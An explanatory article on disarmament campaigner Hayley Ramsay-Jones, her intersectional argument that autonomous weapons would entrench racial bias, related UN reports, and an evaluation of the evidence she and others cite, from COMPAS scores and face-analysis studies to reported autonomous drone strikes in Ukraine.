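# Hayley Ramsay-Jones on racism, intersectionality and autonomous weapons

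## Who is Hayley Ramsay-Jones, and what is she campaigning against?

Hayley Ramsay-Jones is a disarmament campaigner who directs the Geneva office of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation with official standing at the United Nations. She works with Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Much of the coalition's early material dealt with the laws of war and international security, whereas Ramsay-Jones focuses on racism. She argues that such weapons would carry existing racial bias into the use of force, and that people who face several kinds of discrimination at once would suffer most.

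SGI's *Contact Us* page lists her as Director of the Geneva Liaison Office, working on disarmament. In an interview for Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she said the office works mainly on human rights education, climate justice and disarmament, and takes a "race-sensitive, intersectional approach" to disarmament. Intersectionality, an idea from Black feminist thought, holds that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism act in combination and should be analysed together. She explains that the approach involves pointing out that weapons harm marginalised groups most, and making disarmament organisations examine how they reproduce inequality themselves. Much of her work in 2020 and 2021 concerned the second of these aims.

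### Autonomous weapon systems

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners also call these weapons "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons".

Suppose an army sends a small armed drone over a strip of border at night, set to fire on any warm, upright, moving shape. The soldier who launches it chooses the area, the hours and the general description of a target, but does not choose a specific person or know whom the drone will hit, or exactly when and where. If a shepherd walks through the strip and matches the description, that match is enough to make the drone fire.

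A drone pilot watches the camera feed remotely, picks out a particular person and fires. An autonomous weapon could be an identical aircraft, and both might take off, navigate and land by themselves, but no human selects the target of each attack by the autonomous weapon. A program that only recommends targets to a person, who then decides whether to shoot, therefore falls outside the definition, although in practice the person may do little more than approve its recommendations.

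Ramsay-Jones objects to autonomous weapons that attack people, as opposed to objects such as incoming missiles. She describes them as weapons that "target, injure and kill based on data-inputs and pre-programmed algorithms". She is also concerned about their use outside war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that governments are likely to use these systems in law enforcement as well as in armed conflict, and the coalition's aims extend to policing and border control. These uses matter to her case because most of her examples of biased technology come from civilian life.

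### Stop Killer Robots and SGI

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, according to its *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists. The coalition called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for most of its first decade, and at first it sought a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2024) gives the aim as a treaty that would prohibit systems that target humans or operate without meaningful human control. Such control means that a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop a particular use of force, though governments and campaigners still dispute exactly what this requires.

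The coalition had 183 member organisations in 66 countries by early 2022, and Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* entry now lists more than 270 in more than 70 countries. A Steering Committee of about ten organisations governs the coalition. SGI was not on the committee in 2020 or 2021, so Ramsay-Jones has worked on the coalition's thinking about race through an ordinary member organisation.

SGI belongs to the Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist movement in the Nichiren tradition based in Tokyo. The movement has over 12 million members, according to SGI's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2025* (2025). SGI has held consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council since 1983, which allows it to attend and address many UN meetings. It has offices in New York and Geneva for this purpose. Its disarmament work covers nuclear and autonomous weapons. SGI joined the coalition in 2018, according to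 its *Faith Communities Reject Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

### Her work up to 2020

On 25 April 2018, the same year SGI joined, Ramsay-Jones read out a joint statement by religious groups at a UN meeting in Geneva on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Religion News Service's *Faith communities issue interfaith statement calling for urgent action toward nuclear abolition* (2018) describes the event.

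Her best-known text on autonomous weapons is "Intersectionality and Racism", a chapter added to the *Campaigner's Kit* in February 2020. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada prepared the kit's first edition in March 2019, with chapters on legal arguments, global security, human control, and gender and bias, but none on racism (Hunt, 2019). According to the author's note in the 2020 edition, Ramsay-Jones was already director of SGI's Geneva office, had drawn attention to algorithmic bias and facial recognition, and had helped the Stop Killer Robots coalition analyse how autonomous weapons would perpetuate inequality. The coalition later published the chapter separately as *Intersectionality and Racism* (Stop Killer Robots, 2021).

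Around the same time, she wrote a submission, *Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons*, for the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. The rapporteur was then preparing a report on new information technologies. She also made a video for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, which used it to launch its report *Smashing the Patriarchy*. The video is on SGI's page *What's a Feminist Perspective on Killer Robots?*

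There is some direct evidence that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted her analysis. A page on race that the coalition added to its website in 2020 uses her phrase "race-sensitive, intersectional approach" and repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from her chapter on the stages at which racism enters the making of artificial intelligence. The coalition also acknowledges there its own failures to address systemic racism, meaning racial disadvantage that institutions, laws and habits produce whether or not any individual intends it.

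### The Working Group on Intersectionality

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set up a Working Group on Intersectionality in May 2020, according to its annual report for that year (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2022). SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) reports that the Steering Committee created the group because it recognised that systemic inequalities exist within civil society, including in campaigning organisations. The group was to improve the coalition's own diversity and inclusion and help it take an intersectional approach to its work. It would make recommendations, and the Steering Committee would decide what to do with them.

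The coalition invited Ramsay-Jones, Thompson Chengeta and Wanda Muñoz to be founding members of the group because they had already worked on these questions. Chengeta came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In the following months he spoke at coalition events about personal data in weapons and the discriminatory effects he expected from them. Muñoz came from SEHLAC, a Latin American network on human security. The Nobel Women's Initiative's profile *It is unacceptable for a machine to decide, basically on its own* describes her long work with war victims and people with disabilities, including helping to shape the victim assistance provisions of the treaty banning cluster munitions. She later co-wrote an article on what autonomous weapons would mean for disabled people (Muñoz Jaime, in *The risks of autonomous weapons*). Together, the three could cover race, gender and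 disability. Chengeta's and Muñoz's organisations both had seats on the Steering Committee that the group advised, but Ramsay-Jones's organisation, SGI, did not.

The group held its first official meeting in August 2020, after the murder of George Floyd on 25 May had set off protests against racism around the world. In June, the coalition issued a statement of solidarity with the protesters, conceding that "we and civil society have failed to address systemic racism". The coalition dates the group to May, so the idea for it probably came before the protests.

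It is hard to establish what the group went on to produce. SGI mentions one document, the group's terms and conditions, which the coalition put on its website. In its 2020 annual report, the coalition described the group's task but named no recommendations the group had made, and it did not mention the group in its 2021 report. The group may have lapsed when coordination of the coalition passed from Human Rights Watch to Article 36, another founding member, in March 2021, or it may have continued to give advice in private.

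### The forum and the UN statement

SGI and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also led a more visible effort alongside the working group. They jointly hosted the Humanitarian Disarmament Forum, a yearly gathering of activists who seek to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, and gave it the theme of race and intersectionality. On the event's page, *Race and Intersectionality Humanitarian Disarmament Forum 2020*, the hosts say they decided to hold the forum before Covid-19 emerged. It therefore cannot have begun as a project of the working group, although the two had the same purpose and Ramsay-Jones took part in both. The hosts say they chose the theme because the movement had become more feminist over the previous few years but had been slower to deal with race.

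The first part took place online from 19 to 21 October 2020, with 115 participants from 40 countries. Ramsay-Jones opened it with Mary Wareham, then the coalition's coordinator, and both urged disarmament organisations to commit to a race-inclusive, intersectional approach. (The coalition spelled her surname "Ramsey-Jones" in its report of the event and in a UN statement a year later.) Participants then sorted themselves into "affinity groups" by racial identity, so that people with similar experiences of racism, or of advantage from it, could talk among themselves with outside trainers. A year of self-study followed, with a monthly book club and webinars. Ramsay-Jones also opened the closing session on 3 November 2021. SGI's *2021 Humanitarian Disarmament Forum on "Race and Intersectionality"* (2021) puts attendance at about 65, down from 115 at the start. The session was meant partly to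 assess what participants had changed. SGI's account describes the panel and the workshops but gives no example of a change in any organisation.

A month earlier, on 8 October 2021, Farah Bogani, a project officer at the coalition, had raised the same concerns with governments. She delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Civil Society Statement on Race and Intersectionality in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Bogani drafted the text, and Ramsay-Jones was the only contributor from outside the coalition's staff. Ramsay-Jones had been asking which communities suffer from autonomous weapons, and the statement extended that question to other weapons, including nuclear weapons, armed drones and landmines. It also called the lack of a deliberate anti-racist approach in disarmament "a monumental oversight". The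 statement had 84 supporters on the day and 99 two weeks later. Most were organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. That is wide support within the movement, though signing a statement takes an organisation little effort. In its report for 2021, the coalition said the forum had strengthened its members' commitments to diversity and inclusion, and cited this statement as evidence.

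### Work since 2021

In the undated *Real Stories* interview, Ramsay-Jones looks back on the events of 2020. The interviewer asked which kinds of digital dehumanisation worried her most. The coalition uses this term for reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. She answered that all of it did, and that the deeper problem was the human tendency to regard some groups as less worthy than others. As long as that lasts, she said, harmful uses of technology will keep appearing. She added that, as a dark-skinned person, she wonders "will I be seen" each time she uses an automatic soap dispenser or a facial recognition system. She campaigns because machines that determine who lives and who dies "haven't been normalised yet", so people alive now can still refuse them.

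On 27 August 2024 she spoke by video link at an interfaith event on killer robots in Geneva, held alongside a UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, and raised algorithmic bias before about 40 people. That October, while the First Committee was meeting in New York, she joined coalition campaigners in London for a street action under the slogan #VoteAgainstTheMachine. SGI's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2024* (2024) includes a photograph of her there and describes the purpose as showing states that regulation should catch up with technology. Her colleague Hayato Yamashita had delivered SGI's statement on autonomous weapons at a large intergovernmental conference in Vienna in April.

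Her audience in 2025 was more specialised. In February she took part in a workshop on bias in military AI and compliance with the laws of war, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) convened with support from the German government. SIPRI drew on the discussion for a later publication. Ahead of UN consultations in May, the Red Cross and the coalition briefed diplomats from the Pacific islands, South-East Asia and the Caribbean, and Ramsay-Jones joined a briefing in New York. SGI contributed an analysis of AI bias and its implications for the use of force. In November SGI also sent a representative, unnamed in its report, to a round table in London on the "pipeline of harm", the passage of civilian technologies into military use.

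On 23 July 2026, SGI issued a statement on behalf of the whole organisation calling for a comprehensive ban on systems designed to select and engage human targets (SGI, 2026).

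## How does she argue that autonomous weapons would be racist?

Ramsay-Jones makes her case most fully in "Intersectionality and Racism", her chapter for Stop Killer Robots. She takes from the writer Reni Eddo-Lodge the view that racism persists partly through malice, carelessness and ignorance, and quietly helps some people while hindering others. On that view, a weapon that holds no prejudices itself could be racist because of what it does to people of colour, whatever its designers believed or intended. International law takes a similar approach. Achiume (2020), in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, her report as UN Special Rapporteur on racism, notes that the UN convention against racial discrimination covers distinctions whose "purpose or effect" is to impair people's rights.

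### What she means by intersectionality

Ramsay-Jones uses the term "intersectionality" to cover prejudice about disability and class as well as racism and sexism. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in a 1989 paper, "Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex". Crenshaw argued that courts which treated race and sex as separate kinds of discrimination overlooked Black women, who could be treated differently from both Black men and white women. Ramsay-Jones traces the idea further back. Her notes list Crenshaw's paper and four earlier works, by Angela Davis, bell hooks, Cherríe Moraga and Gloria Anzaldúa, and Audre Lorde.

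A medical calculator once used in the United States caused a harm of this kind. Achiume's successor, Ashwini K.P. (2024), explains in her report *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* that it estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. Two race-based corrections gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates than white women with similar characteristics. Doctors who trusted these lower estimates might have steered Black and Hispanic women towards further surgery. A hospital could easily have missed this if it compared all its Black patients with all its white patients, because the calculator did not affect men. Comparing men with women would not have revealed it either.

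Ramsay-Jones accepts that studying one form of discrimination at a time is useful, provided the analyst remembers that people can face several at once. Her chapter is mostly about race. She combines race and sex most clearly when she discusses face-analysis software, which made most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women. Another of her examples, California's gang database, consisted mainly of men of colour. She does not compare the two cases, but the difference matters because the group most endangered by a weapon could depend on the description it uses to select targets.

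### The argument step by step

Her argument has seven main steps, though she does not number them. Some are empirical claims that evidence could confirm or refute now. Others are moral judgements, or predictions about weapons that armies and police might use.

1. Artificial intelligence is not neutral at any stage, from design to regulation (empirical).
2. Biased data lead to decisions that produce more biased data (empirical).
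3. Automation can turn one prejudiced decision into a great many (a prediction).
4. Communities of colour often bear the costs of new technology and miss its benefits (empirical), and this is unjust (moral).
5. Opaque systems make discrimination harder to find and correct (empirical).
6. No one would clearly answer for an unlawful killing by a machine (a prediction), and this would wrong the victims and their families (moral).
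7. Automated force would therefore deepen racial hierarchy (a prediction), which is a reason to oppose it (moral).

Ramsay-Jones first argues that Western technology works best for white men because they develop most of it. She adds that companies sell governments products that they know were trained on biased data, and governments then use these products on the public. Her examples cover design, production, distribution and use, but she says much less about regulation and gives no example of a racially biased rule.

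Bias can also enter through a designer's choice of what to measure. Achiume describes a US health-care algorithm that its developers considered "race-blind" because race was not one of its inputs. The algorithm used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed. But low past spending can reflect poor access to care as well as good health. Black patients received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, so they were less likely to get extra help. A sensor cannot directly detect that someone is an enemy fighter, so weapon designers would also have to choose a measurable proxy, such as a person's movements, clothing or possession of an object.

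Ramsay-Jones uses predictive policing, in which software forecasts where offences will occur from crime records, to show how biased data can perpetuate themselves. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 40 offences there and 20 in the second. If the software then allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first neighbourhood again gets twice as many, and the next month's figures are the same. Police could not tell from the records that the two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of offences. If the software instead sends every spare patrol to the area with the most recorded crime, the gap in recorded crime grows.

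Ramsay-Jones sees a similar danger in gang databases. Police can list people without telling them or suspecting them of any crime. Those people may then face closer surveillance, higher bail, heavier charges and more aggressive encounters with officers, and immigrants may face deportation. Labelling an area a crime "hotspot" could also lead officers to expect more crime there, and so to stop or arrest more people, according to research for the British government cited by Ashwini K.P.

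Ramsay-Jones writes that one or several prejudiced officers cause a certain number of discriminatory cases, but biased software risks "amplifying discriminatory instances to an unprecedented scale". An officer works in one place at a time, and a colleague may act differently, whereas every copy of a program can repeat the same mistake. The harm depends on how biased the program is, so this argument needs support from the earlier claims about design and data.

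Her main example of unequal harms and benefits comes from medicine. James Marion Sims, a 19th-century American surgeon known as the "father of gynecology", performed painful experiments on enslaved Black women. Ramsay-Jones credits him with reducing maternal deaths, although his best-known operation repaired a childbirth injury. She points out that the maternal death rate among Black women in the United States is three times that among white women. In her view, Black women suffered for medical advances that still benefit white women more.

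She sees the same pattern in facial recognition and automated decisions. Ashwini K.P. gives a more recent example from medicine. The public image collections that researchers use to train skin cancer software contain few pictures of dark skin, and studies suggest that the software performs worse on it. Ramsay-Jones does not say what benefit an autonomous weapon would bring, or to whom. Most obviously, an army could keep its own soldiers out of danger while the people in the area it attacks bore the risk. Whether that is unjust is a moral question that better target recognition alone would not settle.

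### Hidden decisions and missing culprits

Two of the steps concern what happens after a system has caused harm. Ramsay-Jones uses the common term "black box problem" for systems whose own creators cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. If nobody can reconstruct a decision, it is hard to show that race affected it. Achiume adds that contracts and intellectual property laws can shield the code and data from outsiders. Companies have few duties to prove that their systems do not discriminate, while claimants usually have to prove that the systems do. Ashwini K.P. says that judges can often examine whether a person's decision was intentional and justifiable, but that automated decisions often leave less evidence of that kind.

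Ramsay-Jones argues that many countries already struggle to hold police and soldiers responsible for unlawfully killing people of colour. Autonomous weapons would make this harder, because blame might fall on the programmer, the manufacturer, the commanding officer or "the machine itself", and each of the people involved could blame another.

Her colleague Thompson Chengeta later wrote about the subject at length. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, Chengeta (2022) connects this accountability gap with racial oppression. Chatham House's *A History of Racial Bias in the Use of Lethal Force*, which appears to be part of the same chapter, considers what would have followed if an autonomous weapon had killed George Floyd. The public could see a police officer, Derek Chauvin, murder him, and protests followed. If a machine had killed him, officials could have blamed a technical error, and people would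 have found it harder to describe the death as racist. Ramsay-Jones is mainly concerned that victims would not get justice, while the Chatham House text also raises the concern that the public would stop recognising racism at all.

### From biased software to racial hierarchy

Ramsay-Jones concludes that automating violence could lead to biased killings and also "amplify power disparities based on racial hierarchies". Biased killings would occur if a weapon wrongly or disproportionately selected people of colour. Power disparities could grow even if the weapon selected its targets accurately, because some states and police forces would own such weapons and other people would be subject to them.

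She presents this as a continuation of colonial violence, but says little about the history of weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots covers some of that history on its web page about race, arguing that former colonial powers in North America and Western Europe have been the largest producers of weapons, and have tested and used them widely in colonised countries and small island states.

She is careful in places, writing that killer robots "would" entrench existing inequalities but "could" exacerbate them. Stop Killer Robots goes further in an undated statement, saying that anti-personnel systems would "inevitably" have disproportionate effects on marginalised communities. Her argument does not establish inevitability, because evidence that many systems are biased only makes biased weapons more likely.

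Her argument also assumes, largely without saying so, that weapons would inherit the faults of civilian technology. Her examples come from search engines, courts, policing and medicine, and she does not examine any particular weapon. Some faults would carry over more easily than others. A weapon that used face recognition could directly inherit that technology's errors. The feedback in predictive policing, however, depends on a steady supply of new arrest records. A weapon would produce similar feedback only if someone recorded the people it attacked by mistake as legitimate targets and used those records to guide later attacks.

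### Why campaigners must change too

Ramsay-Jones also argues that the disarmament organisations opposing these weapons must deal with racism and unequal power among themselves. She says they should ask whose voices are absent, confront misuse of power, and look at who dominates discussions. The coalition's Working Group on Intersectionality was one attempt to do this.

She calls inclusion, visibility and ownership essential "in order to break cycles of violence" because she thinks weapons and exclusion have the same causes. Systemic racism, in her view, keeps "creating new ways to reinvent itself". A ban on one weapon would leave those causes in place, and a movement that reproduced racial inequality would help to sustain them.

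She also argues, more practically, that a lack of variety within a movement weakens its legitimacy, accountability and solidarity. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots raised a similar concern about policy in a statement on race delivered at the UN in 2021, to which Ramsay-Jones contributed. It asked who leads the discussions and develops the policies, and whose experience and expertise are missing, and warned that racial assumptions in law and decision-making affect disarmament. This matches her account of technology. If developers overlook faults that do not affect people like themselves, campaigners and diplomats may too.

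Someone could doubt that a more diverse campaign would make the world less violent and still accept that it would notice harms a narrower group had missed. Achiume reaches a similar conclusion about technology companies. She wants racial and ethnic minorities to have a real share in decisions about design and use, and calls for "a genuine shift in power" instead of tokenism.

### Her submission and the two UN reports

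Ramsay-Jones also sent the UN a submission called "Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons". Achiume had invited written contributions on how big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence threaten racial equality. The deadline was 31 January 2020, according to powerlaw.africa's *UN calls for submissions on new technologies, racial equality and non-discrimination* (2020). If Ramsay-Jones met it, she finished the submission shortly before her chapter appeared in the *Campaigner's Kit* that February. Neither the call nor Achiume's report shows what she asked for or what she added to the chapter.

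In her report of 18 June 2020, Achiume, like Ramsay-Jones, rejects the idea that technology is neutral, connects bias with the narrow range of people who develop it, and uses London's gang database as an example. Achiume explains more fully why engineers cannot solve the problem alone. The problem, she writes, is at heart political, social and economic, so better mathematical models will not "cure" discrimination. She also urges states to reject "colour-blind" regulation, which treats everyone alike and ignores the different positions that groups start from.

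These similarities do not show that Ramsay-Jones influenced the report. Achiume does not discuss autonomous weapons. She credits several submissions by name, including those from the campaign group Avaaz and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, but not Ramsay-Jones's. She cites an earlier UN report and research by other organisations for the gang database. She does say she benefited from submissions in general, so she may have read Ramsay-Jones's.

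Achiume wants states to assess a technology's effects on racial equality before public authorities adopt it, and to involve marginalised groups in its design. She accepts that preventing discrimination may sometimes require outright bans until the risk of harm is "sufficiently mitigated", and cites San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by local government as a good example. Such a ban could end once the technology improved. If states applied the same test to weapons, someone would have to decide how much racial disparity in killing was tolerable. Ramsay-Jones proposes no such threshold in her chapter. Her concerns about accountability and racial power would also remain even if developers reduced a system's bias.

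Ashwini K.P. did discuss autonomous weapons, in three paragraphs of her 2024 report. She sees a serious risk of "deadly racial discrimination". A weapon compares what its sensors detect with a "target profile", the description of what it should attack, and she thinks such profiles are likely to include race, gender and age. She adds that apparently neutral criteria such as weight or heat could reflect the biases of programmers and society, and that a government could deliberately write a discriminatory profile. She thus explains some of the connection between biased software and weapons that Ramsay-Jones leaves out.

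But the support for it is fairly thin. Ashwini K.P. relies largely on campaigners and journalists, and not all of her examples fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. She refers to reports that Israel has used remote-controlled quadcopters against Palestinians, along with the Gospel and Lavender, systems that generate targets but do not attack them.

The Special Rapporteur cites "Gender and bias", a text by Ray Acheson on the Stop Killer Robots website, for her claim that target profiles probably include race. The coalition's work therefore reached her, but she does not name Ramsay-Jones or cite her chapter. She makes no recommendation specifically about autonomous weapons, though she recalls that the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had earlier called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robotics. Her own, broader advice is that states should "consider prohibiting"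 artificial intelligence systems that have been shown to pose unacceptable risks to human rights, including those that violate the prohibition of racial discrimination.

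## Does the evidence support her argument?

Most of the studies that Ramsay-Jones cites found racial disparities, but her chapter for Stop Killer Robots misdescribes several of the results. The public evidence on autonomous weapons themselves is much more limited, and none of it measures racial bias.

### Reoffending scores

Ramsay-Jones writes that software gave African Americans a risk score 45% higher than that of white offenders of the same age, gender and criminal record. The figure comes from "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years. The scores came from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe.

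Using a statistical model that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant, the reporters found that a Black defendant was 45% more likely than a comparable white defendant to get a medium or high score rather than a low one. The 45% refers to this probability, not to the scores themselves, and the difference in odds was larger, at about 61%. For the model's baseline defendant, being Black raised the probability from about 18% to 26%. Critics have since argued that COMPAS scores depend on age in a way the model did not capture, which would make the estimate unreliable.

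Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the two sides measured fairness differently. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. (This 45% is a separate result.) Northpointe found that, among defendants rated higher risk, similar shares of each race, roughly 60%, went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses. The recorded reoffending rates are also open to question, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest.

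A weapon would raise the same problem. Civilians have most reason to care about their chance of being attacked by mistake, which resembles ProPublica's measure. A commander deciding whether to trust the weapon might prefer Northpointe's. An army could truthfully report that its weapon was equally reliable for two groups while innocent people in one group faced twice the risk of being attacked.

### Face analysis and face recognition

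In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of African and European parliaments. The products had to classify each face as male or female, not identify the person, although Ramsay-Jones presents the study as one of facial recognition.

IBM's product misclassified the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Ramsay-Jones's "34.4% error margin" is the gap between those two rates. Her figure of over 19% for darker-skinned people also appears to be a gap, between IBM's results for darker and lighter faces. These slips make little difference to her point, and the true error rate for darker-skinned women was slightly higher than the number she gives. It matters more that these errors were in classifying gender, not in identifying people. A weapon searching for a named person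 would have to match a face against a list, and the gender errors do not show how often it would match the wrong person.

Her next example does involve identification. She says that London's Metropolitan Police misidentified "more than 98% of people who attended" a carnival celebrating Caribbean culture, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. But Big Brother Watch's *"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed* (2018) reports that 98% of the force's *matches* were wrong. A match is an alert that a passing face resembles one on a watch list. Big Brother Watch found through freedom of information requests that the system had wrongly matched 102 people and correctly matched two, neither of whom was a wanted criminal. Ninety-five of the wrong matches came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival.

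That count is uncertain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports only two false matches at the 2017 carnival and one in 2016 (EFF), but it may have counted only the alerts that officers accepted. According to The Washington Times (2018), the police told the BBC that they did not regard the wrong alerts as false positives, because officers made further checks. This defence would not apply to an autonomous weapon, which by definition attacks without such a check.

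The 98% figure also doesn't measure racial bias, because it isn't broken down by race. When few people in a crowd are on the watch list, even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. The following numbers are invented to show how this happens.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People scanned | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| False-match rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | |
| False matches | 5 | 50 | 55 |
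| Real targets, all detected | | | 10 |

The system raises 65 alerts, and 55 of them (about 85%) are wrong. Group B accounts for 50 of those 55 mistakes, or 91%. If both groups had the same false-match rate of 0.055%, there would still be 55 false matches, split about evenly between the groups. So most alerts are wrong because targets are rare, and most of the mistakes fall on Group B because its false-match rate is higher. A seller could still advertise that the system was right about more than 99.9% of the people it scanned.

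In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the false-match rates of real facial recognition systems often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more. Many algorithms did worst on African and East Asian faces, but some developed in China did well on East Asian ones. This supports Ramsay-Jones's claim that the people who develop a system, and the data they use, affect whom it works for.

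Recent British results are mixed. The head of the Metropolitan Police has admitted that the technology performed poorly at the early carnivals but says it has improved considerably, according to The Blaze's *UK police face wave of backlash over live facial recognition tech*. The force reportedly counted 457 arrests and seven false alerts from January 2025 until that summer's carnival. In its own review of the year to September 2025, it reported ten false alerts from about three million faces, and eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate for each group, but the imbalance is in the direction Ramsay-Jones would expect.

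In a test published in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory examined the software that police used to search a national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches returned false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. This is better evidence for her intersectional argument than *Gender Shades*, because it concerns identification and because looking at race alone would have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women.

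### Gang databases

Ramsay-Jones reports that 78% of the people on the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix were Black, compared with 27% of those responsible for violent offences. Amnesty International published the same figures in 2018, but the 27% refers to those responsible for serious youth violence. The Matrix listed suspected gang members, who are a different group, so the percentages need not be equal. Still, a nearly threefold difference gives good reason to suspect the way police chose names. The force stopped using the Matrix in 2024.

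Her American figures are harder to interpret. People of colour made up 99% of New York's gang database, and men of colour made up 90% of California's, but she doesn't compare these shares with those among people who belonged to gangs or committed the relevant crimes. It is more revealing that California's auditors found 42 babies under a year old in the database, 28 of whom were recorded as having admitted to being gang members.

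Police officers put people on these lists, so the lists are evidence of bad records more than of biased artificial intelligence. But Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon that relied on databases of criminals or combatants might disproportionately target any groups overrepresented in them. The weapon could recognise every face correctly and still attack people who should never have been on the list.

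### What recent autonomous weapons detect

The reported cases from 2024 to 2026 come from the war in Ukraine. A June 2026 report said that Ukrainian forces had tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, killing Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article, states as fact that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers in what seems to be the same test. The drones' maker said that artificial intelligence had identified the targets.

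There is more evidence about a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had operated autonomously. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer containing images of the terrain, along with code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

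Operators had apparently sent the drone to a petrol station to pick out propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Ruberry's shorter *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also cites experts who say these were the first such deaths.

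All three outlets rely on the New York Times, whose account comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts. Its reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. The deaths are well established. The drone was probably autonomous, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one side's investigation.

Most drones with machine vision have only used it to stay locked onto a target that an operator chose, so they fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that recognises equipment and objects, typically from about a kilometre away in combat. The software can fail badly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes January 2024 footage of a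 Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

None of these accounts describes a weapon that selected people by their faces, and none provides direct evidence of racial bias. Reports of the 2024 test are unclear about which features the software used to find soldiers. In Zaporizhzhia, the victims were near the wrong object, and no one has suggested that their appearance affected what the drone targeted. There appears to be no public test comparing an autonomous weapon's mistakes across racial groups, so the lack of evidence does not show that such weapons are fair.

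How far evidence about policing software applies to weapons depends on the weapon. Errors in face recognition are weak evidence about a drone that looks for tanks. Human Rights Watch generalises too far when it concludes from studies of face and speech recognition that people of colour would be at higher risk from AI weapons in general.

The effect of a recognition error also depends on the system's task. A drone that often failed to notice dark-skinned people might be less likely to attack them if it was looking for people to attack, but the same fault could kill them if the drone was supposed to call off attacks when civilians were nearby.

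CSIS says target-recognition models need constant updates from the battlefield to remain accurate. A model trained on one front might therefore make more mistakes in a country with different clothes, vehicles and habits. Those mistakes could harm people there even if the software never detected their race. This is still a prediction, but it applies to more weapons than the evidence about faces does.

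The closest test Human Rights Watch cites concerns disability. A scholar tested a model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. More data increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. This supports Ramsay-Jones's wider concern about people whom designers overlook, though one test of a model cannot show how a finished weapon would behave.

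### Accuracy, human bias and audits

Defenders of the technology can point to rapid improvement, which is serious evidence against the claim that bias in software is permanent. When researchers repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM's had halved to about 17%. In 2025, the British government said that it had bought a replacement for its police search software, and that the new software could run without significant differences between groups.

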